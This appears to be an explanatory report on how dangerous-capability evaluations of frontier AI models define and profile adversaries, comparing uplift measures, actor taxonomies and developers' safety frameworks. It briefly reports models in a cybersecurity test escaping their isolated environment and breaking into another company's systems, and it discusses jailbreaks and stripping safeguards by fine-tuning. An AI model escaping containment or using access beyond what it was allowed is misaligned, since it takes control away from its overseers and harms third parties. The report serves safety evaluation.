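# Modelling the adversary in dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

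## Why dangerous capability depends on who uses the model

A dangerous-capability evaluation is usually a set of tests of whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm. Developers run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The tests mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. A test may consist of exam questions on laboratory technique, a practice network for the model to break into, or a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model.

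Developers use the results to decide on safeguards and release. Several have published safety frameworks that name capabilities they would consider intolerably risky without safeguards. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the tests establish whether a model has any of those capabilities. If it does, some frameworks require particular safeguards or security measures, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments. A company may limit a model to verified users if the model crosses a lower threshold, and may withhold it from the public if it crosses a high one, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model over cybersecurity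 concerns. A developer cannot reverse the decision to release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

The capabilities in these frameworks are mostly things a model would enable a person to do, so the answer changes with the person.

### Actors start at different distances from harm

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses ladders and gates to explain why dangerous capability depends on who uses the model. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, regardless of how bad the outcome would be. The ladder represents the actor's expertise, money, equipment, materials, staff and access. Almost all actors start with some of these. A model can add only some rungs,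 such as information, working code or help with a failed step. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material.

The same model can help a novice, an expert and a state programme to different degrees. A novice adversary, meaning a person who intends harm and has at most a basic technical background in the field, needs help with many steps. The model may help with several of them and still leave the novice unable to complete an essential one. An expert adversary, already trained and practised in the field, needs help with fewer steps. The model may only save the expert time, or it may solve the one step that was holding up the work. A state programme has staff, buildings and materials but may lack know-how. Musheno cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists,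 industry or civilian nuclear plants. The same model would be of almost no help to an amateur who wanted a nuclear weapon.

Evidence about what one of these actors can do is therefore a poor guide to what another can do. In 2026 researchers used language models trained on genomes to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 designs, of which 16 were viable. As CSIS points out, the work required expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. It is good evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory can do with such models, but very weak evidence of what a novice can do.

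Dangerous capability depends less on the user in computer security, where the whole operation takes place online. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Musheno reads the incident as a case of models carrying out much of the attack by themselves. When that happens, the user's own knowledge of hacking matters less.

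### The terms, on a harmless task

Suppose an archive asks volunteers to transcribe eighteenth-century parish registers in difficult handwriting. All the figures in this example are invented.

The volunteers get 40 entries in 100 right with dictionaries and web search, which is the *baseline*, and 70 with a language model. The model's *uplift* is how much better people do with it than with the tools otherwise available, in this case 30 points. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Amazon, sets the baseline at publicly available tools such as ordinary internet search, open literature and community forums.

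*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting senses of "uplift". A paper from RAND, an American research organisation, applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next. The definition can also depend on the actor. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that for a low-skill person working alone, uplift might simply mean completing the protocol with limited materials and no new equipment.

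*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model's release adds to what existing tools and models already allow. If an older, free model already brings the archive's volunteers to 68 entries, the new one adds two, even though its uplift over web search is still 30. A developer who looks only at marginal risk may find every release in a long series negligible while the total risk grows. Looking only at uplift over web search may lead a developer to blame a new model for something people could already do the year before. Zhang adds that two laboratories that assume different adversaries are measuring from different baselines, so their results may look comparable when they are not.

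A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. The archive's equivalent would be deciding in advance to stop paying for a second reader once assisted volunteers get 90 entries right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader term *risk threshold* for a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers specific action when exceeded. Some evaluators set numerical thresholds. Gupta and colleagues, for example, call uplift "material" only if the difference is statistically significant and amounts to at least a tenth of their scoring scale.

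*Elicitation* is work done on or around a model to bring out its full performance. The archive might show the model three correct transcriptions before each new page, or ask for five readings and keep the most common one. It might also build a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The archive's scaffold could cut each page into lines, pass them to the model, keep a list of local surnames and send doubtful readings back. Coding assistants also use scaffolds. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven systems, hypothesizes that an agent cannot operate without a loop, a tool and some memory, and that the first few additions bring most of the gain.

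*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself through further training on chosen examples, such as a thousand lines in one parish clerk's handwriting. Developers also use it to make models safer, for instance by teaching them to decline certain requests, but this makes capability harder to measure. If the ordinary model declines every entry that mentions a cause of death, it scores zero on those entries, and the archive cannot tell whether it could have read them. The archive can find out by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version trained or adjusted not to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "low-refusal models".

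### Domain skill and elicitation skill

Someone can have *domain skill*, which is knowledge of the task itself, without knowing much about AI models. A palaeographer reads old handwriting for a living but may never have done more with a language model than type a question into it. A software engineer with *elicitation skill*, which is knowledge of how to get performance out of an AI model, could build the archive's scaffold in an afternoon and have no idea whether the transcriptions were right. Zhang separates the two skills as "prior domain knowledge" and "technical sophistication", in a scheme that also covers an adversary's organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

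Many evaluations classify participants as novices or experts by domain skill alone. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum for that skill. In three of their four weapon domains, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course and could have started, but not finished, a degree in the field. The study recorded participants' experience with language models in a survey and tried to balance it across groups. Balancing keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the result still reflects the recruits' particular mix of AI experience, which the study's definition of a non-expert doesn't cover.

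People described as novices can be new to biology but well practised with models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recruited people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, some of whom had worked in language-model evaluation and prompt engineering. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns about two groups that are convenient to recruit. Employees of AI companies may have more technical skill than many threat actors, and people with security clearances may know far more about the domain. These differences may affect uplift differently, because extra elicitation skill raises only the score with the model, whereas extra domain skill also raises the baseline.

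The skills are also not fully independent in practice. A person who cannot tell good output from bad will have trouble choosing between five attempts, however well they write prompts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, found that access to models did not improve completion of its main sequence of tasks, though few participants in either group finished it. One explanation it offers is that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. It also acknowledges that more proficient novices might have achieved more.

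### Notation

Fix one task and one model. Let a be an actor, with a given domain skill, and let E(a) be the set of elicitation methods that a can afford in skill, money, time and access. Each method e in E(a) might be a plain question, a hundred repeated attempts, a scaffold or a round of fine-tuning. Write p(a, e) for the rate at which a succeeds with the model under method e, and p₀(a) for the rate at which a succeeds without it. Then:

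Capability for a under method e = p(a, e)

Uplift for a under method e = p(a, e) − p₀(a)

For the archive's volunteers, p₀ is 0.40, p is 0.70 and uplift is 0.30.

Evaluators make one of three assumptions about the user, and each gives a different number. Under the typical-user assumption, they average p(a, e) over the methods people actually use, weighted by how often people use them. Under the expert assumption, they replace a with an actor b who has more domain skill, and record p(b, e) under the methods b happens to use. Under the best-elicited assumption, they keep the actor's domain skill fixed and take the maximum of p(a, e) over every e in E(a), which is the most that known methods can extract within that actor's budget.

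For any one actor, the typical-user figure cannot exceed the best-elicited figure, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the capability an evaluator measured and what better elicitation would have reached. Since p₀(a) does not depend on e, weak elicitation lowers measured capability and measured uplift by the same amount. Domain skill, however, affects success both with and without the model. If a palaeographer gets 85 entries right unaided and 95 with the model, she ranks first by capability, with 95 against the volunteers' 70, but last by uplift, with 10 points against their 30. The best-elicited figure can rise or stay the same as E(a) grows, but it cannot fall, so a claim to have tested "the best-elicited adversary" is undefined until the evaluator states a budget.

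The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how far apart the average and the maximum can be. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with access to models scored 0.253 on average, while a model working alone scored 0.492. Copying out the model's answer is about the easiest method there is, so if the novices had access to that same model, the maximum over E(a) was at least 0.49, nearly twice their average. Models alone often outscored assisted novices in the study, but not always. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211.

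### Safeguards on and off

Safeguards can reduce the capability an actor can get from a model. Refusals and filters remove some methods from E(a) and make others harder to use, because the actor needs skill and time to get past them. The actor's reach is the maximum capability they can elicit with the methods that remain. It cannot exceed what the model can do with its safeguards off, and it may be far lower for an actor with little elicitation skill.

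Developers usually want the safeguards-off figure first. One practical reason to test low-refusal versions, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that ordinary safety training masks capabilities that even actors with modest resources could currently recover through basic fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse). The Amazon study compares one model before and after extra mitigation, which may not be the same as comparing it with safeguards off and on. In the first round of tests, before release, the model exceeded the threshold for material uplift in one of four weapon domains. Amazon then added safety training and updated its content filter, and it reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests under the same framework. Because that framework defines its actor as a non-expert, the second result is reassuring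 about non-experts of the kind it describes, but it doesn't show what someone practised at evading filters would get from the same model.

In a much-quoted finding from Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. This is decent evidence that safeguards seldom interrupted this kind of work, but we can infer little from it about how they would hold up against a person who stated a harmful purpose. The tasks were benchmark problems in biology, and a filter may let those through and still stop an open request for help with a weapon. The figure also rests largely on written comments, so a participant who never mentioned a refusal counts as having had no trouble.

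For open-weight models, the two quantities are close. Zhang notes that anyone who holds the weights can disable outside monitoring and filters, remove the safety behaviour by fine-tuning, and share the altered copy. An actor without the skill to do this can download a version that someone else has altered.

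## Describing an adversary by skill, resources, access and time

Even when people have a model's weights, what they can do with them depends on their skill, money, equipment and patience. An evaluator must make assumptions about each of these before choosing a test. An *actor profile* is a written statement of those assumptions, which the evaluator fixes before testing starts. In the notation above, it describes the actor a and limits E(a), the set of methods the actor can use.

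Evaluators often leave their assumptions about the adversary vague. Zhang found that some developers' published frameworks use labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and proposed replacing these labels with six attributes.

### Six attributes and their tiers

*Technical sophistication* is elicitation skill and *prior domain knowledge* is domain skill, both already discussed. *Organisational capacity* is the structure of the group the actor works in. *Operational infrastructure* is the equipment and facilities the actor already has, while *financial capacity* is the money available to get more. *Time horizon* is how long the actor pursues the goal, including preparation.

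Zhang took these capacities from four earlier works: two RAND reports, a study of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which breaks a cyberattack into seven stages. Zhang included a capacity only if it would help someone cause harm with an AI system, so motive is not on the list. A profile takes one tier, or a range of tiers, from each row of the table.

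| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs and controls own copy of a model | Advanced: builds workflows and tools around models | Expert: changes a model's weights | Pioneer: extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed: no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows concepts, can follow protocols | Educated: some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Authoritative: intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
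| Organisational capacity (C) | Siloed: one person, or a cluster of up to 4 | Group: about 4–12 people, informal leader | Specialized: 12–30 people, defined roles | Structured: 30–100 people, central command | Institutional: 100 or more people, formal knowledge management |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
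| Financial capacity (F) | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000–$50,000 | Moderate: $50,000–$1 million | High: $1–10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: 1 day to 1 week | Deliberate: 1 week to 1 month | Sustained: 1–6 months | Enduring: over 6 months |

The technical tiers adapt STIX 2.1, a vocabulary that security analysts use to exchange information about attackers. Its sophistication scale runs from people who use tools without understanding them to people who discover and exploit unknown weaknesses. Zhang rewrote the steps for AI and checked them against course syllabuses. The fourth technical tier is very wide, covering both fine-tuning and pre-training (training a new model from scratch). Yet Zhang's own cost examples place a cluster of chips for fine-tuning in the third financial tier and frontier pre-training in the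 fifth.

Zhang bases the account of domain knowledge on a model of how adults acquire skills and on research into tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down. A history of weapons programmes by Ouagrham-Gormley adds a useful middle category, the sub-expert, who has advanced theoretical knowledge and a specific discipline but no practical experience of weapons development. The organisational tiers come mainly from Kilberg's analysis of 254 cases in the Global Terrorism Database, and each tier adds one feature to the one before, such as a leader or defined roles. Levels of infrastructure differ first in access, then in control, then in scale. Someone who works in a university laboratory has privileged access that the university can withdraw, while a dedicated actor owns the laboratory.

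The financial cut-offs are based on what past attackers spent. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Zhang puts the September 11 attacks at about $900,000 in 2026 dollars and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo at about $69 million. There are few cases near the top, and Zhang calls the highest tier preliminary. The attribute is also meant to measure what a group could have raised, and spending gives only a lower limit on that.

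For time, Zhang uses two sources that measure different things, and treats both as rough proxies. One is the American Terrorism Study, in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates for planning and preparation. The other is a set of network intrusions investigated by the security company Mandiant, where attackers in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected. That figure may reflect the victims' monitoring as much as the attackers' plans.

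Zhang's terrorism figures also seem to contain a mistake. Zhang says the middle half of planning periods ran from 20 to about 95 days, but the same passage gives 95 days as the median and 285 days as the upper quartile. If the quartiles are right, half of the plots took more than three months to prepare, and an evaluator who treated 95 days as a long planning period would give the adversary too little time.

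### RAND's single scale and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's ratings

RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024 to help AI companies stop thieves from copying their models. The report sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", which RAND developed in consultation with security experts.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
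| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
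| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades |

Attackers in each tier can do everything that attackers in the tiers below can do. This helps a defender decide how much security to buy, because protection against a stronger attacker should also cover weaker ones. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same tier as a ten-person criminal syndicate because defending against either takes a similar investment.

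An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would need very different tests for those two. The single scale is also a poor fit for actors who rank high on one dimension and low on another. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with less than $1,000, several months to spend and a place in a university laboratory. This person's budget fits OC1, but the time available fits OC3. RAND acknowledges that the scale simplifies, and invites readers to adapt it if it doesn't fit the threats they foresee.

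RAND later applied the same tiers to the theft of a different asset, research know-how, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The experts consulted for the report rated human intelligence threats, along with exploiting weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers in all five tiers. If an employee is willing to describe a technique, it matters little whether the attacker's budget is $1,000 or $1 billion.

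The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had the narrower purpose in 2024 of assessing how AI might affect biological misuse in the near term. As Zhang describes the scheme, Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson separate individuals from groups and rate each on four abilities: AI research, training foundation models, customising models, and biological research. Unlike Zhang's table, the scheme distinguishes fine-tuning an existing model from training a new one. But none of the ratings covers money or time, so an evaluator could not use them alone to set a token budget or a deadline.

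### From attributes to test settings

The adversary's money limits how much computing a test may use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process and companies charge for) or in hours on GPUs, the chips that run the models. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which success rates on cyber tasks rose with token budgets. Earlier evaluations with small budgets had underestimated what an attacker could do with a model's help.

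The time available to the actor determines the length of a trial with human participants. Together with money, it determines how many attempts the actor can make at each task, and Zhang points out that company frameworks don't settle whether five or a hundred attempts would be realistic. Participants also need some hours to get used to the test environment, because otherwise a short trial mostly measures how they cope with unfamiliar software.

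Technical sophistication determines which elicitation methods to allow. Testers who stand in for a Basic actor might only write prompts, including jailbreaks. For an Advanced actor they would add a scaffold, and for an Expert, fine-tuning. Infrastructure determines which tools testers get, from software libraries to laboratory equipment. Zhang asks evaluators to justify which tier their test environment represents. Organisational capacity determines whether the test uses one person in one sitting or a team that works over many sessions and divides the labour.

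Domain knowledge determines whom the evaluators recruit. When a test has no human participants, Zhang suggests giving the model the steps that the actor would already know. If the archive from the earlier example wanted to learn how much a model would help a palaeographer, it could include her list of common abbreviations in the prompt. Without the list, the model might fail on abbreviations that she already knows.

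Money, time and equipment raise the baseline, p₀(a), just as domain skill does. The control group in a trial should therefore have the same hours and budget as the group with the model, and be free to spend the money on alternatives such as textbooks or paid advice.

### A worked profile

Suppose evaluators are worried about a group of five people who want to misuse a general-purpose model in biology. Two members have master's degrees in a life science but have never run a laboratory project on their own. A third is a programmer who can connect a model to other software. The group has an informal leader, $20,000 and three months, but no access to a laboratory. Each member can spare ten hours a week. All the figures in this example are invented, apart from one token price.

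In Zhang's notation, the profile is [S3, P3, C2, I1, F2, T4]. The evaluators recruit teams of five with the same mix of backgrounds. The teams work on harmless stand-in tasks that involve planning and troubleshooting. Because the group has no laboratory, the teams do everything on a computer with public software and databases. The programmer in each team may build a scaffold, but nobody may fine-tune the model.

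The evaluators next estimate how many attempts the group can afford. They assume that it would spend half its money, $10,000, on models and keep the rest for other expenses. Zhang gives a price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in April 2026. At that price, $10,000 buys about 3.3 billion output tokens, ignoring the cost of input. If one attempt at a subtask uses two million tokens and the project has 40 subtasks, the group can afford 41 attempts at each.

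But the group also has to check the model's output. Five people working ten hours a week for 13 weeks have 650 hours in total. If they spend half of that time checking, at an hour per attempt, they can check 325 attempts, or about eight per subtask. The right setting is therefore eight, because a correct answer doesn't help the group if nobody recognises it. In a cyber test where software immediately confirms whether an attempt has worked, money would be the tighter limit and the setting would be 41.

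The trial could last the full 13 weeks. Full-time teams could work 650 hours in just over three weeks, but they would have less chance to read widely on the subject or return to a problem after a break. Evaluators who shorten the trial should say so.

Replacing the programmer with someone who can also fine-tune a model moves technical sophistication from S3 to S4. In this example, fine-tuning costs $4,000 and takes 45 hours that would otherwise have gone into checking.

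| Setting | Original profile (S3) | Changed profile (S4) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | Prompting and scaffolding | Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning |
| Model versions tested | The released model | The released model and a fine-tuned copy |
| Money left for tokens | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Attempts per subtask that the money allows | 41 | 25 |
| Attempts per subtask that the group can check | 8 | 7 |
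| Team size, science training, tools and trial length | As above | No change |

The control teams don't need to repeat their work, because they have no model to fine-tune. If the evaluators had changed the group's domain knowledge instead, they would have had to recruit new people for both arms of the trial.

The change to S4 also depends on the group's access to the model, which Zhang's table leaves out. The group can fine-tune the model only if its weights are public or its developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Someone with the skill to alter a model may have no way to reach its weights, so a usable profile needs a seventh line for the kind of access the actor has.

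### Where the attributes run together

The table allows 12,500 combinations of one tier per attribute, many of which match no real adversary. For example, it is hard to imagine an organisation with central command, 80 members and less than $1,000. On RAND's single scale, by contrast, people, money, time and infrastructure all increase together. In reality they are imperfectly correlated, so an evaluator who changes one attribute at a time should check that the result is still a plausible adversary. The table also doesn't show how many people fit each profile.

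Money is the hardest attribute to keep separate, because it can buy several of the others. Zhang tries to do so by defining infrastructure as what the actor controls now and financial capacity as what the actor could acquire. But our group could pay a freelance developer to build its scaffold, or rent space in a commercial laboratory. If the evaluators still allowed the full $10,000 for tokens, they would be counting the same money twice. A profile should therefore describe what the actor has on the first day and which purchases the evaluators will allow. Money can also be a poor guide to strength when an actor has already invested. RAND notes that a state with existing infrastructure can carry out an attack for much less than it would cost to develop the capability from scratch.

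Skill is no easier to specify. Over three months, a group can learn some of the biology it lacked at the start, and a coding assistant might build the kind of scaffold that Zhang's table lists only for an Advanced actor.

The tiers are coarse. One evaluator could give an F2 adversary $1,000 and another $50,000, so a profile should state the amount as well as the tier. People other than the taxonomy's author, Zhang, also need to test the boundaries between tiers. The taxonomy began as a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, and Zhang alone judged whether it met the thirteen criteria for a finished taxonomy.

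Zhang's own examples don't quite fit the table. The graduate researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer chat interfaces but is rated S2, a tier for people who run their own models. The criminal group in the second example rents its infrastructure but is rated I3, a tier for actors who own and control theirs. These may be slips, but they suggest that two laboratories could easily give the same adversary different ratings.

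### The adversary in FUSE

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of the table because it describes its adversary explicitly. The framework, used to evaluate twelve commercial language models on chemical and biological misuse, assumes an adversary with general scientific literacy but no domain expertise or wet-lab resources. This person can query a commercial model repeatedly through its API (the interface that lets other software send it requests), hold long conversations with it and add material to its context.

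The adversary's domain knowledge is fairly clear, at P1 or P2. Infrastructure is partly clear, because we know the adversary has no laboratory but not what computers they have. Technical sophistication is harder to place, because the description fits both someone at S1 who types prompts and a programmer at S3 who uses an API to automate the whole process. The statement omits organisation, money and time. FUSE tests how well each model resists several rounds of pressure. Without a budget or a deadline, a reader cannot tell whether the number of rounds matches what the adversary could attempt, or whether a more patient one would have got further.

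FUSE specifies the adversary's access, which Zhang's table omits. Its adversary is "black-box", meaning they can send requests to the model but cannot see or change its weights. Its listed exclusions include long-running autonomous agents and attacks on the software around the model. This description of the adversary is less useful for the framework's small cybersecurity pilot, where the attacker's lack of a wet laboratory hardly matters.

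The adversary in the tests is also better equipped than the one in the statement. The questions draw on benchmarks compiled by experts, and an automated agent applies pressure that escalates with each round. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their evaluation therefore "conservatively bounds" the uplift available to a non-expert with structured templates. That claim goes too far, because FUSE has no baseline without the model and so cannot set an upper limit on what a non-expert would gain. Its automated judge also gives much higher scores than human experts do, so Jin and colleagues use FUSE only to rank models by how well they resist this kind of pressure, not to measure absolute risk.

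### Fixing the profile before the results

Researchers in medicine and economics often publish a pre-analysis plan, which commits them to a method before they see their data. This is meant to stop them from picking the analysis that gives the answer they want. Zhang wants actor profiles to serve the same purpose. Developers would publish complete profiles in their safety frameworks, and the model card for each release would explain how the tests dealt with each attribute. An outside auditor would check both documents and file the profiles in a public registry, with any dangerous details removed and a timestamp from before the results were known. The registry would also show which kinds of adversary nobody had tested.

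Suppose each attempt at a subtask has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 34% with eight attempts and 88% with 41. If the developer's threshold were 50%, an evaluator who chose the number of attempts after seeing the results could decide whether the model exceeded it.

Companies that build evaluations give similar advice for practical reasons. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* (2024), by Irregular, a firm that works for AI developers and governments, recommends deciding who might cause harm, and how, before designing any test. Irregular thinks it is better to have the difficult arguments at the design stage than after the results are in. But it also warns that defining every threat in advance is often impossible, and suggests refining the threat models as the tests develop.

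Those two pieces of advice are compatible if evaluators date each version of a profile and stop revising it before they test the model. If they discover a better prompt or a cheaper way to fine-tune halfway through testing, they should report the result under the original profile and separately report what the new method added.

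## The adversaries named in company frameworks and official guidance

Most of the twelve developers in Zhang's survey describe an adversary in their safety frameworks, but none has published a complete actor profile. Zhang took the frameworks in force on 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of the people who might use a model for CBRN or cyber harm. Some developers give a level of education, and one gives a budget and a deadline. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no one in either domain.

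### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for each kind of harm it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert, a term the framework does not define, to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the work itself once connected to tools and equipment.

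Neither threshold covers an expert whom the model helps with a known threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law, puts help that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three CBRN tiers. That makes sense for an expert who could already do the work alone, because the model's uplift would be small, but it is harder to justify for a specialist who is stuck on one step outside their own field.

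OpenAI measures the novice's gain against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so a new model can reach High even if a free model already offers the same help. Under a separate provision, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

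OpenAI defines its cybersecurity capability levels by what the model can do, without specifying who is using it. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal. Even then, the user would need money and access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached Critical, includes the proviso "with the right tools and access".

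The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s wording for High cyber capability almost exactly, but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". A test for that actor would need a team and a shared budget, and OpenAI gives neither a headcount nor a sum. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Presumably many more people could cause harm on the smaller scale, yet both documents describe the novice and the expert in the same way.

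### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to revise its *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan and a two-week pause in some of the company's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger isolation for the company's research systems, wider monitoring and a demand for more evidence that models behave as intended during training.

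These changes concern what a model might do of its own accord. The 2025 framework already treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as separate sources of harm, and the August announcement adds nothing about the user's skill, money or time. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable) and a safety review before each new stage of a model's development and use, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

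The old thresholds still appear to be in use. OpenAI applied the Critical label to Astra in September and to a specialised hacking model in November, the latter reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### The other developers

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and its actors are "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and one example of its actors is "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Zhang took both descriptions from version 3.1 of the company's policy and found no description of a cyber adversary there. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect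 on 8 July. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the CB-2 wording may have changed.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework ranks adversaries by resources, referring to "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN and "well-resourced state actors" for cyber. It also distinguishes people who misuse a model from people who steal it. Google DeepMind argues that the actors likely to gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be able to mount a theft at RAND's OC3 level, the tier of criminal syndicates and insiders.

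Microsoft's February 2025 framework ranks adversaries mainly by skill. For example, a medium-skilled actor might have a science or engineering education, and an expert has PhD-level education in a related field. Meta's April 2026 framework combines skill with resources and group size, from small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors to a well-resourced group of high-skilled ones. For cyber, Meta judges a model by whether it can find, for much less money or time, what would take human expert teams a month or more.

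Amazon's February 2025 framework refers to "a non-subject matter expert" for CBRN and a person with undergraduate-level understanding for cyber. In the uplift study by Gupta and colleagues, people partway through a relevant degree could count as non-experts, which shows how broadly Amazon interprets the CBRN category.

The most specific adversary is in a 2024 policy from Magic, a company that builds coding models. It describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of compute and has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". An evaluator could turn much of that into test settings. At the price Zhang gives for Kimi K2.5, $1 million buys about 333 billion output tokens, a hundred times what the five-person group in the earlier example could afford. But Magic doesn't specify the actor's access to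 the model or what counts as a substantial chance. The adversary will also become stronger each year as computing prices fall and $1 million buys more.

The table's entries come from Zhang's survey, except for the OpenAI rows and Amazon's baseline. The baseline comes from Amazon's uplift study. A dash means the survey contains no quotation on that point.

| Developer and date | Actor | Harm | Baseline | Elicitation promise |
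|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry (April 2025) | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Known threat | Tools available in 2021 | High end of expected elicitation by threat actors |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry (April 2025) | Expert, or no human at all | Highly dangerous new threat | None in the threshold | Same |
| OpenAI, High, cyber (April 2025) | None; "small organizations" in the May 2026 document | Attacks at greater scale | Existing bottlenecks | Same |
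| OpenAI, Critical, cyber (April 2025) | None; at most someone who sets a goal | Exploits or new attacks against hardened systems | None in the threshold | Same |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (April 2026) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Known chemical or biological weapons | – | – |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (April 2026, since updated) | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Novel chemical or biological weapons | – | – |
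| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Low to medium resourced (CBRN); well-resourced states (cyber) | CBRN and cyber misuse | – | – |
| Meta (April 2026) | Small low-skill cells up to well-resourced skilled groups (CBRN) | CBRN and cyber misuse | Cost and time of expert teams (cyber) | Competent, motivated adversaries suited to the deployment |
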